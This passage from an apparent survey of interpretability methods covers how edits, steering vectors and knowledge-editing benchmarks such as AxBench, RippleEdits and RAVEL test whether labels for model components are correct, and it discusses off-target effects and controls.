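makes the layer write the emoticon piece's original output after commas. The researcher would choose $\kappa$ so that the coefficient of $w_c$ has the same sign and typical size as it does on emoticons. If the piece promotes emoticon endings, ")" and "D" should become more likely after commas, and more so than when the researcher uses the output vectors of other pieces. A null result would be weaker evidence, because the last layer may turn this output into an emoticon ending only when the current token is a colon.

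The researcher could also use ordinary ablation. If the piece promotes emoticon endings, removing it should lower the log-probability of those endings at the marked emoticons. The researcher should also remove all six pieces together, in case the other five compensate when only one is removed.

Bushnaq and colleagues did something similar with brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They removed the two pieces that contributed most directly to this prediction, separately and then together:

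| Pieces removed | Probability of ">" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | – |
| Piece in the last layer | 0.158 | 1.24 |
| Piece in the third layer | 0.243 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.046 | 2.48 |

The model shifted probability to other symbols such as ")", so it apparently still predicted a closing symbol. This supports the claim that the two pieces help to select ">" in particular, which the emoticon edit could not have shown. But the test used only one prompt and had no matched controls, and the researchers picked the pieces because they contributed heavily to ">", so some drop in its probability was almost certain.

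### Rescaling a piece labelled "German"

In August 2026, one of VPD's developers used the same decomposition for fine-tuning. He trained only the strengths $m_c$ of selected pieces, much like scaling singular values, and left all vectors unchanged. He aimed to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English.

He began with the 16 components that seemed most specific to German. When there was little German training text, training their strengths damaged German more than LoRA did for the same damage to English. But it also usually ruined French, Spanish and Italian. This was predictable from the labels, since most described foreign-language text in general and only one mentioned German alone.

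He then trained a single number, the strength of that piece. Training on four tokens of German text raised the model's loss on German to about 10.8, the level of random guessing, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens to do the same. The comparison favours the single piece, because the decomposition and the labels had already used a lot of German text.

The side effects are more informative about the label. The training objective mistakenly protected only English, but changing the single component still left French and Spanish almost intact, while LoRA usually damaged them. An adapter restricted to the same weight matrix also damaged them, so the component's location doesn't explain the difference.

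Italian did get worse, however. The developer had the piece's activating examples checked, and they suggested that it also responds to some Italian. The label was too narrow, and the edit revealed this because he measured languages the label didn't cover. In this respect, the experiment is a better test than the emoticon edit, where the tokens to score were selected using the piece's own activity.

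The experiment still mostly tests what triggers the component. Training produced two edits that destroyed the model's German predictions. One reversed the component's sign, and the other made it enormously stronger, which caused more side effects. If the component helps the model predict German, reversing it should do harm, but it is less obvious why strengthening it should. The model's original training had probably already set the component to roughly the best strength, so a large change in either direction makes predictions worse. The same would be true of almost any component active mainly on German text, whatever it writes.

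Setting the strength to 0 and checking which German words become less likely would give more information about the output. A component labelled "French" would be a useful control. Changing its strength should make the model worse at French but not at German. If changing each component made the model worse at both languages, neither label would be specific enough.

### Larger models

All of these edits were made on one small model, and VPD's pieces may be harder to label in larger ones. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested this by showing a judge model four passages that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece, then having it pick the odd one out. For VPD pieces from one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, the judge was right 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the passages that activate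 a piece have nothing recognisable in common, no short label can describe what triggers it, so there is no label for an edit to test.

Their own method reached 62% on the same matrix. It learns the pieces together with a set of features in the model's activations, and switches each piece on only when its matching feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce their matrix's output, whereas VPD relies on the model's final predictions. VPD's poor score may partly reflect its settings, since Bushnaq and colleagues say several need careful tuning for each new model. In their own small model, VPD's pieces did about as well on this kind of test as the features found by standard methods.

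Cao and colleagues left out VPD's adversarial training, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their pieces are easier to label, but it is less certain that a piece has no effect when its feature is inactive. This makes it more important for a label test to measure the edit's effect on text where the piece is supposed to do nothing.

They also checked whether what a piece writes matches what activates it. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, estimated which of its features each piece affected most, and had a judge compare the passages that activated the piece with those that activated the feature. This examines the half of the label that the emoticon edit left out, for 200 pieces per method. But the method itself produces some of the match, because a piece can strengthen a feature only on tokens where the piece is active. A label can also be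 correct when the two meanings differ. For example, a piece could respond to the eyes of an emoticon and write its mouth.

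## Adding a labelled direction while the model runs

Steering adds a component's output vector to the model's activations whatever the text is about, whereas the emoticon edit kept the component's trigger and replaced its output vector. The researcher checks whether the added vector makes the model produce what the label names. If it does, the vector can cause the behaviour, but the model may never use it that way on its own.

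### Running and scoring the test

A steering test has four steps:

1. Choose a direction $v$. For a labelled singular direction, this is the output direction $w_k$. For a sparse autoencoder feature, it is the vector that the autoencoder adds, in proportion to the feature's activity, when it rebuilds an activation. A simple baseline is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
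2. Choose a layer, usually the one the component belongs to.
3. Choose a strength $\alpha$, and replace each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$ while the model writes.
4. Score the text for the named concept and for fluency.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, turned the last step into a benchmark. A judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept ($c$), whether it follows the user's instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

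$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose the label is "baseball" and the instruction asks for advice on renting a flat. A response that just repeats "baseball" might score 2, 0 and 0, for an overall score of 0. Fluent advice that mentions a baseball ground and answers half the question might score 2, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

The overall score is a good measure of how useful the edit is for controlling the model. The concept score matters more for testing a label because it is the only one of the three that depends on the label. The other two help show whether the edit has broken the model.

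### What a steering effect is evidence for

Suppose a researcher adds the water direction's $w_k$ during a passage about the Sahara, and the model starts writing about rivers. This fits the label "promotes water words". But steering replaces the coefficient $\sigma_k r_k^\top x$ with a number the researcher chose, so the result would be the same even if $r_k^\top x$ were zero on every text. Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, but not what triggers the direction or whether the behaviour depends on it.

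Joshi and colleagues call a vector that passes such a test a "control handle". They would want more evidence before saying that the model represents the concept with that vector. For example, the vector should work on new kinds of text, affect little besides the concept, and combine with the model's other computations as the explanation predicts.

A failed test doesn't prove the label wrong either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a model's activations can contain a concept in a form that doesn't line up with the output, so adding the difference in means has no effect. The vector may also represent the concept poorly. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the activation differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are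 clearly separate.

In other cases the label is right but the researcher predicts the wrong effect from it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model family that is active on the word "primary". At high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature that represents the current word should have this effect, but someone who expected the model to write mainly "primary" might have concluded that the label was wrong.

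### Raising the strength

Arad and colleagues also steered with a feature whose output vector promotes the word "hair". At low strength, the continuation of "She saw a" didn't change. At medium strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it wrote "hair" again and again. The high-strength result is the least informative about what the feature does in normal text.

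Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off across hundreds of concepts. With every steering method they tried, stronger edits made the model worse at following instructions. The concept score rose with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. They multiplied each strength factor by the direction's largest recorded activation, so a factor above 1 adds more than that maximum.

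Some features respond only to very strong edits. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that didn't respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% in layer 36. A finding of "no effect" therefore means little without the range of strengths tested.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes steering as "controlled damage". If the named concept appears while the text is still fluent and on topic, the label explains the result better than damage does, but the evidence is much weaker if the concept appears only once the text is incoherent. Publishing the scores at every steering strength is therefore better than publishing only the best one. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and scored it on five others, which guards against luck, but the strength was still selected to make the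 label succeed.

### Steering sixteen heads towards the truth

Researchers have also used steering as evidence of *where* a model represents something. Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses probes to choose a few attention heads, then steers those heads to make the model more truthful. Each probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using a single head's activations. Steering the 16 heads with the best probes made answers more truthful, and steering all the heads did no better. This seems to suggest that the model represents truthfulness in those 16 heads.

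Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe on its 128 output numbers at the last token. The steering vector was the difference between the head's average outputs for true and false answers, scaled by how much the head's outputs normally vary in that direction.

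Judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and Wang and Veitch multiplied the two averages so that a model couldn't score highly by refusing to answer. They compared the 16 heads chosen by probes with 16 random sets of 16 heads, steering each set with its own vectors at a range of strengths. Steering the chosen heads produced much higher scores ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

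The result looks strong and the control sensible, but the same activations determine both which heads to choose and which vectors to add. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the difference between its two averages may be mostly noise, so the head gets a bad vector. The random heads could therefore have failed because of their vectors rather than their locations. To separate these explanations, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location.

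### From a rank-one weight update to steering

They searched for these edits by fine-tuning, which changes weights, so they first had to show how a weight update corresponds to steering. Let $r$ be the residual stream before an attention layer. Let $o$ be the outputs of the layer's 32 heads joined into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and $W = [W_1, \dots, W_{32}]$ the output matrix. Ignoring the MLP layer and the rescaling, the stream afterwards is $r' = r + Wo$. Steering the heads with a vector $\theta$ gives

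$$r + W(o + \alpha\theta) = r' + \alpha W\theta .$$

A rank-one update to the output matrix gives

$$r + (W + b a^\top)\,o = r' + (a^\top o)\, b .$$

The vector $b$ corresponds to $W\theta$, and $a^\top o$ corresponds to the strength $\alpha$, except that $a^\top o$ changes with the input.

This form doesn't show which heads the edit uses, because $b$ is a vector in the stream and has no separate part for each head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced $b$ with $Wb$:

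$$r' + (a^\top o)\, W b = r' + (a^\top o) \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_h b_h .$$

Now $b_h$ is the vector that the edit adds to head $h$. The edit applies only to the chosen heads if $b_h$ is zero for all the others.

Training then adjusts $a$ and $b$ on pairs of a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. With $\pi$ for the edited model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ for the original's, it aims to bring

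$$\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

close to a fixed target. The highest target they tried was 5, which means multiplying the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 150.

### Optimised edits at random heads

Training this kind of update in all the heads gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI. Wang and Veitch treated this as the best result any edit could achieve. Optimised edits at the 16 chosen heads came close to it. Without a control, that result would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

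But optimised edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, even though ITI vectors at the same heads had done little. The vectors were therefore at fault, since editing these heads could make the model truthful.

Sixteen heads might offer enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each. The edits at five of these heads matched full tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the 24 are typical, between 100 and 400 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass this test. Even if a correct label always passed, the likelihood ratio would be only about 5, and closer to 1 for sets of 16 heads. Hase and colleagues' results on stored facts also suggest that a successful edit is weak evidence for a label.

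The algebra helps explain why the edit works at so many heads. A head can write any vector in a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream, and the edit needs only one useful vector in that subspace. Also, limiting $b$ to one head restricts where the edit writes, but $a$ still reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit "at one head" can use information about truthfulness from any of the others.

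The original ITI comparison may still have some value, because nobody optimised those vectors to produce truthful answers. It suggests that later layers respond to the average difference between true and false answers in the chosen heads. A useful follow-up would compute the random heads' vectors from much more data. If the random heads then performed as well as the chosen ones, noise would explain the original gap.

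### The remaining difference on multiple-choice questions

After optimisation, the heads chosen by probes still did slightly better than random heads on one measure, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score, which compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers. The gap was smaller than with ITI vectors.

Wang and Veitch suggest these heads might be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes. The two don't always match, because a model may give a true answer twice the probability of a false one and still write neither if both are very unlikely. Wang and Veitch don't consider the observed difference rigorous evidence even for this narrower claim.

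The result may have a simpler explanation. The probes learned to separate true and false answers from the same kind of fixed list, so choosing heads by probe accuracy favours heads that respond to such lists. Repeating the comparison on true and false statements from a different source and in a different format would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result doesn't support using these heads to monitor whether a model is being truthful, because edits elsewhere can change what it writes.

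### Different vectors with the same effect

As with locations, steering in different directions can have the same effect on the output. If some vector $n$ has no effect on later layers, adding $v + n$ changes the output in the same way as adding $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue on this basis that behaviour alone can't show which vector represents a concept.

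They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed classifier scores for the trait by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. By the usual convention, differences below 0.2 are negligible.

However, the classifiers missed a large change. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's logits about as far as steering did. The distances for formality were 41 for the added vector and 44 for steering, and those for truthfulness were 118 and 113. In Llama, the added vector moved the logits less than steering did, by 64 compared with 119 for formality. These vectors therefore weren't in the part of the space that has no effect on later layers. They had much the same on-target effect but different off-target effects, so a researcher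 who measured more than the named trait could have told them apart.

### Labelled features and simpler baselines

The largest steering tests of labels use sparse autoencoder features, because thousands of these features already have labels. Wu and colleagues took 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically generated descriptions of features. For each label, they had a language model write texts containing the concept it describes, and collected other texts without that concept.

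They then tested two things: whether a method could detect the concept in a text, and whether it could make the model produce it. Detection scores are the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Steering scores run from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
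| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Labelled features did poorly on both tasks. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so for many concepts, another feature fits the label much better than the one that has it. But switching to that feature didn't improve steering. Linear probes show this gap between detection and steering more clearly, since they detected concepts almost perfectly but could barely steer.

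Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. Prompting is also a hard baseline to beat, because developers train these models to follow prompts. The difference in means is a fairer comparison for testing a label. It uses only the concept's name and 144 short texts, and it beat the features that supposedly represent the concept.

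A fixed vector can do much better than any of these features. Gröger and colleagues trained an adapter that only shifts Gemma 2 2B's activations. It scored 0.867 on 500 AxBench concepts, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. These scores aren't comparable with the table because they used shorter responses and different instructions. But the small gap between them suggests that the main problem for labelled features is the choice of vector, not the use of a constant one.

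### Choosing features by what they do

Arad and colleagues argue that the earlier tests used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. Few features do both strongly. Input features are more common in the early layers of Gemma 2, and output features in the later ones.

To find output features, they amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words closest to its output vector become likely. This "output score" needs only one run of the model. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features above a minimum output score:

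| Features or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All labelled features, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original AxBench scores. But in their own test, even the unfiltered features scored higher than they had in AxBench, possibly because the instructions drawn were different or because the judge is unstable. Compared with those unfiltered scores, the filter improved results by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. The filtered scores also leave out concepts whose features failed, while the LoRA scores include every concept. The filter selects features that are more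 useful for steering, but it doesn't show that the labels of the removed features are correct.

Even features that both detect and promote words can produce surprising text. One feature responds to "contact" and has "contact" at the top of the list of words its output vector promotes, but steering with it made the model write "lenses". "Lenses" was further down the list, so someone who labelled the feature from the top word alone would have predicted the wrong result.

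Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each of 11 forums, they kept up to 50 features whose activity best matched the tags. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each feature, using the matching tag as its label. On several forums, the features scored about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench, but below prompting.

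Their pipeline also used Arad and colleagues' output score, but removing it made little difference. Without it, the labels were based only on correlation, yet they still predicted the features' effects. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' view that a feature's activity is weak evidence of how well it steers, and with *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), which reports that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal.

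The kind of concept may explain the difference. A text about baseball usually continues to be about baseball, so a feature that detects the topic also helps predict what comes next. Detecting the word "primary" is less useful for predicting that word, since it usually isn't followed by itself. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the strongest matches and tuned the strength for each feature separately. Some of the gain came from simpler labels, since prompting scored higher with them too. However, the judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to texts that matched the label, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

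### Scoring a label by the text it predicts

AxBench measures whether steering produces the named concept, so a feature with a weak effect gets a low score even when its label describes that effect correctly. The test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues better separates the label's accuracy from the strength of the effect. A judge matches a label to one of three sets of steered texts, each containing 12 short texts generated from three open-ended prompts at four steering strengths. Matching the edits on KL divergence also keeps a label from scoring higher just because its feature disturbs the model more.

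A judge that guesses at random would be right a third of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels from activating examples and 56% with labels from vocabulary projections. If the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses, the first figure means that it recognised them for only about 24% of features:

$$p + \frac{1-p}{3} = 0.492 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.24 .$$

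Combining both kinds of label raised the score to about 66%, or roughly half of the features after the same correction. For features in MLP layers, the best labels reached only 45 to 50%. Some of these failures may come from weak or incoherent steering rather than wrong labels.

The test is also lenient, because the other two sets of texts come from random features. The label "sports" would probably be enough to pick out texts about baseball if the alternatives were about tax law and French verbs. Taking the alternatives from features with similar labels would show whether "baseball" is the right description.

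Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed tests of both what activates the feature and what it causes. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation. These results suggest that one label often can't replace the other, even when both pass the tests.

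### A steering check that is too easy to pass

How much a steering test shows depends on how strict its pass mark is. In August 2026, Manvi and Tajreen decomposed blocks of weight matrices separately and tested the resulting components. They did this for seven matrices in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and all 182 matrices passed.

Steering contributed little to this result because it could have made a difference for only 40 of the 182 matrices. The steering check adds a component's output direction to the residual stream and compares the resulting change in logits with the change that the unembedding matrix predicts. It applies only to the two kinds of matrix that write to the stream, and matrices in the first six layers can't fail it.

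Those 40 could pass with a rank correlation of just 0.05 between the predicted and actual changes, or with an overlap of just 0.05 between the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 predicted ones. Two shared tokens are enough to reach that overlap, since $2/38 \approx 0.053$. The procedure also tried several block sizes for each matrix and kept the best one that passed.

The correlations are more informative than the passes. For the MLP output matrix, they were between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and rose to 0.91 in the last. But even 0.91 is weak evidence about the components. Almost nothing happens to the stream after the last layer, so adding *any* vector there changes the logits roughly as the unembedding matrix predicts. A random direction should pass too, so the pass mark would need to be well above what random directions score at the same layer.

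Manvi and Tajreen say that their components have no labels, so 182 passes out of 182 show that the decomposition meets the paper's technical criteria but don't confirm any label. To test a label such as "bodies of water", someone would first have to attach it to a component and name the words that should become more likely. The current check compares the effect of a vector with a projection of that same vector, so it would give the same result whether the label was "water" or "tax law".

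## Measuring off-target effects and choosing controls

Ablating a component labelled "bodies of water" might halve the probability of "lake" in the heron example. This is much weaker evidence for the label if the ablation also halves the probability of the right word in recipes and tax forms. A researcher therefore needs to know what else the edit changed, and how much a similar edit to another component would change.

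### How off-target effects mislead

An edit that damages a model generally can appear to cause the specific loss that a label predicts. *KnowledgeDebugger* gives an extreme example in which a single ROME edit, meant to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, raised the model's perplexity about 50-fold. After such an edit, the model would do worse at almost any task, so the result would seem to confirm almost any label for the edited layer.

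The cause was the editing formula, not anything special about the layer. ROME is known to go wrong when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, and here the weight change was about a thousand times larger than usual. Two other edits, about Sri Lanka and Germany, did no visible harm.

A component can also pass a test of its label when the label names only one of its functions. If a component helps with both water words and closing brackets, ablating it lowers the probability of "lake" as predicted, and a researcher who tests only water prompts won't notice that the label is incomplete. Measuring performance on many other tasks helps distinguish a second function from general damage. If ten unrelated tasks each lose about 0.3 nats (units of natural-log probability), the edit is probably damaging the model in general. If nine lose nothing and one loses 0.35, the component probably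 has a second function.

Off-target effects can also make a correct label look wrong. Later layers may restore most of the probability lost on water prompts but none of the probability lost on another task, so the edit appears to affect the wrong behaviour. A badly made edit can also make a correct label look wrong, because its off-target damage hides the specific effect.

### Changes that follow from the edited fact

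Some changes beyond the edited behaviour are ones the label predicts. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also say that it is in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, that tests six kinds of related fact. The table shows them for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

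| Test | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings | Should include Prince |
| Compositionality I | Professions of Prince's siblings | Should include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Should include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Should include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson | Should still be his sister |
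| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Should stay the same |

The evaluation included only successful edits and questions about facts the model already knew. Models scored at least 86.8% on the aliasing test in every setting, but did much worse on the other tests. In GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality.

ROME scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, which measures whether other facts about the edited subject stay the same. The model had answered the test questions correctly before the edits, so the edits broke more than 60% of these facts. CounterFact's neighbourhood test would not detect this because it tests other subjects.

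Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found that the model still gave its old answer in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or avoided answering. So in most failures, the edit changed the output in a way it shouldn't have, rather than leaving the old answer in place.

They also tried leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt, with the words "Imagine that". In LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average, so the model could work out many consequences that the weight edit didn't produce. The prompt result is a useful baseline for a label test, because a consequence the model can't derive even from the prompt shouldn't count against the label.

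Even so, if an edit fails to change a fact that should follow from it, that is fairly weak evidence against "this layer stores this fact". The model may store the Space Needle's city and country separately, in which case editing the city would leave the country unchanged. The failure is stronger evidence against the claim that the edit replaced the old fact with an equivalent new one. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger*, projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary showed that before the edit, "South", for South Africa, became the top candidate for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. The model seems to process the inserted answer differently from the original, though one example can't show how general this is.

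### Where the effects of an edit spread

Later work suggests that an edit spreads to facts the model stores in a similar way to the edited one, whether or not they are logically related. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this similarity with gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the probability of an answer. For facts that ought to change, the cosine similarity between their gradients and the edited fact's gradient correlated with how well the change spread, at up to 0.85.

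After being edited to give Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and often answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. A researcher who measured only the probability of "Syria" on prompts about DiCaprio would have counted these errors as signs that the edit generalised.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found a predictor that needs less compute and also works for unrelated facts. Before any edit, they measured how similar the model's activations for two facts were at one middle layer. Across five editing methods and three models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 with how far editing one fact moved the log-probability of the other fact's answer, compared with 0.31 to 0.60 for gradient similarity. They chose the 1,000 pairs of facts to cover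 a wide range of effect sizes, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs.

Randomly chosen off-target prompts will mostly be ones that the edit was unlikely to affect. When testing a label, it is better to include some prompts whose activations are close to those of the target prompts but whose meaning is unrelated.

Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit, a recent method, scored 21% on logical generalization, and none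 of the three correctly answered any question of the second compositional kind.

### What each measure misses

The simplest off-target measure is KL divergence on unrelated text. It doesn't require guessing in advance which words might change, but averaging over many tokens can hide a large local effect. If an edit causes a divergence of 2 at one token in a thousand and none elsewhere, the average is only 0.002.

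Testing only on unrelated text can also miss damage close to the target. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) compared ways of stopping GPT-2 small from writing toxic text. Fine-tuning the model to predict toxic comments badly, while still predicting ordinary web text well, barely changed its loss on ordinary text, from 4.26 to 4.24. But the model became much worse at predicting the same kind of text after a toxic passage, where its loss rose from 4.62 to 7.40. Ablating 12 connections between components left both losses almost unchanged, at 4.28 and 4.62, although it reduced toxicity much less. Measuring the divergence near the target as well as in general text, as in the emoticon edit, would reveal this kind of damage.

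Similar prompts whose answers shouldn't change, such as questions about other landmarks, are better at detecting damage to related knowledge. But they usually come from the same dataset as the edits, and *Moir* points out that such tests can't detect a collapse in other abilities. It cites experiments in which repeated edits reduced mathematical problem-solving performance to zero.

General benchmarks cover more abilities, but they often reduce each answer to one letter or word. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. The edits barely changed its scores on yes-or-no questions about attitudes and personality. To look for other changes, the researchers had the original and edited models respond to the same prompts in free text. One language model proposed a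 difference between the two sets of texts, and another tried to use that description to tell which model had written new texts.

On prompts about people, professions and similar topics, about 37 of 50 proposed differences passed this test. The edited model tended to bring up politics in Albania, Belarus or the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits had involved Tirana, Albania's capital. The differences were modest, with an average score of about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Pope and colleagues also compared another model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, using prompts about personality, and found no differences in 135 attempts, so the procedure doesn't find differences everywhere.

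Benchmark accuracy also stops reflecting further damage once a model is close to guessing. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed 18 of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that combines two types of layer. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 20.2% when they removed all the layers of one type and 19.9% when they removed 18 layers at random. But perplexity was about 268,000 in the first case and 1.75 million in the second.

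A second task can test whether an edit's effect is specific, if the model is about equally good at both tasks. Arithmetic did not meet this condition when compared with copying in GPT-2 small. For the water direction, a better second task would use sentences of the same form about trees or buildings, chosen so that the model gives the right word a similar probability before the edit. The researcher should also match the length of the prompts and the frequency of the answers, since rare words may lose probability more easily than common ones. The second task covers only one other behaviour, so it should be used alongside the broader measures.

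### Scoring the named change and other attributes together

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines measures of on-target and off-target effects in one benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language.

Suppose a method identifies part of the activation for "Paris" as the continent. The researcher replaces that part with its value for "Tokyo" and asks two questions. The model should now say that Paris is in Asia, but that people there still speak French. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the named attribute as intended, and the Isolation score is the share that leave another attribute alone. The overall score is

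$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

The table gives overall scores in Llama 2 7B, on entities that the method hadn't seen during training and on new prompt wordings:

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace trained to change the attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
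| Subspace trained to change it and preserve the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that does nothing would score about 50%, because it would change no named attribute and preserve every other one. An edit that perfectly changed everything would also score about 50%. The sparse autoencoder's 48.6% is therefore no better than leaving the model alone, and even the best result is only 10 to 16 points above that. Reporting Cause and Isolation separately is safer than reporting their average.

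The autoencoder's low score could be another case in which an imprecise edit makes correct labels fail the test. The autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so swapping its features also adds reconstruction error to the model.

Newer work has raised the scores. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts the test to sparse autoencoders by training a mask to choose which features to swap, and *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports an overall score of 0.62 for a newer type of autoencoder. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose both the tokens and the subspace from a written description such as "the country of a city". Their method had the best results on RAVEL for Llama 3 8B at the time. They warn that a method this powerful might put new information into the model instead of finding what is already there. One version scored about 94%, but failed when they required it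 to match tokens one to one.

*AbsTopK* (2025) describes another benchmark score, which measures whether ablating the features for one class of text lowers the accuracy of a probe for that class but not of probes for other classes. This compares several labels with one another. However, probes show which information remains in the activations, not whether the model uses it.

In RAVEL, some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Swapping a city's country also changed its language, and swapping its latitude changed its longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, so the model may not represent those attributes separately.

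Whether a linked change is an error depends on the label. RAVEL counts it as a failure if moving Paris to Japan changes the language to Japanese, whereas Qin and colleagues count it as a success if making DiCaprio a Syrian citizen changes his main language to Arabic. Each choice can be reasonable, since "this direction encodes only the country" and "this layer stores the person's nationality" imply different linked changes. The researcher has to decide before the edit which changes the label implies.

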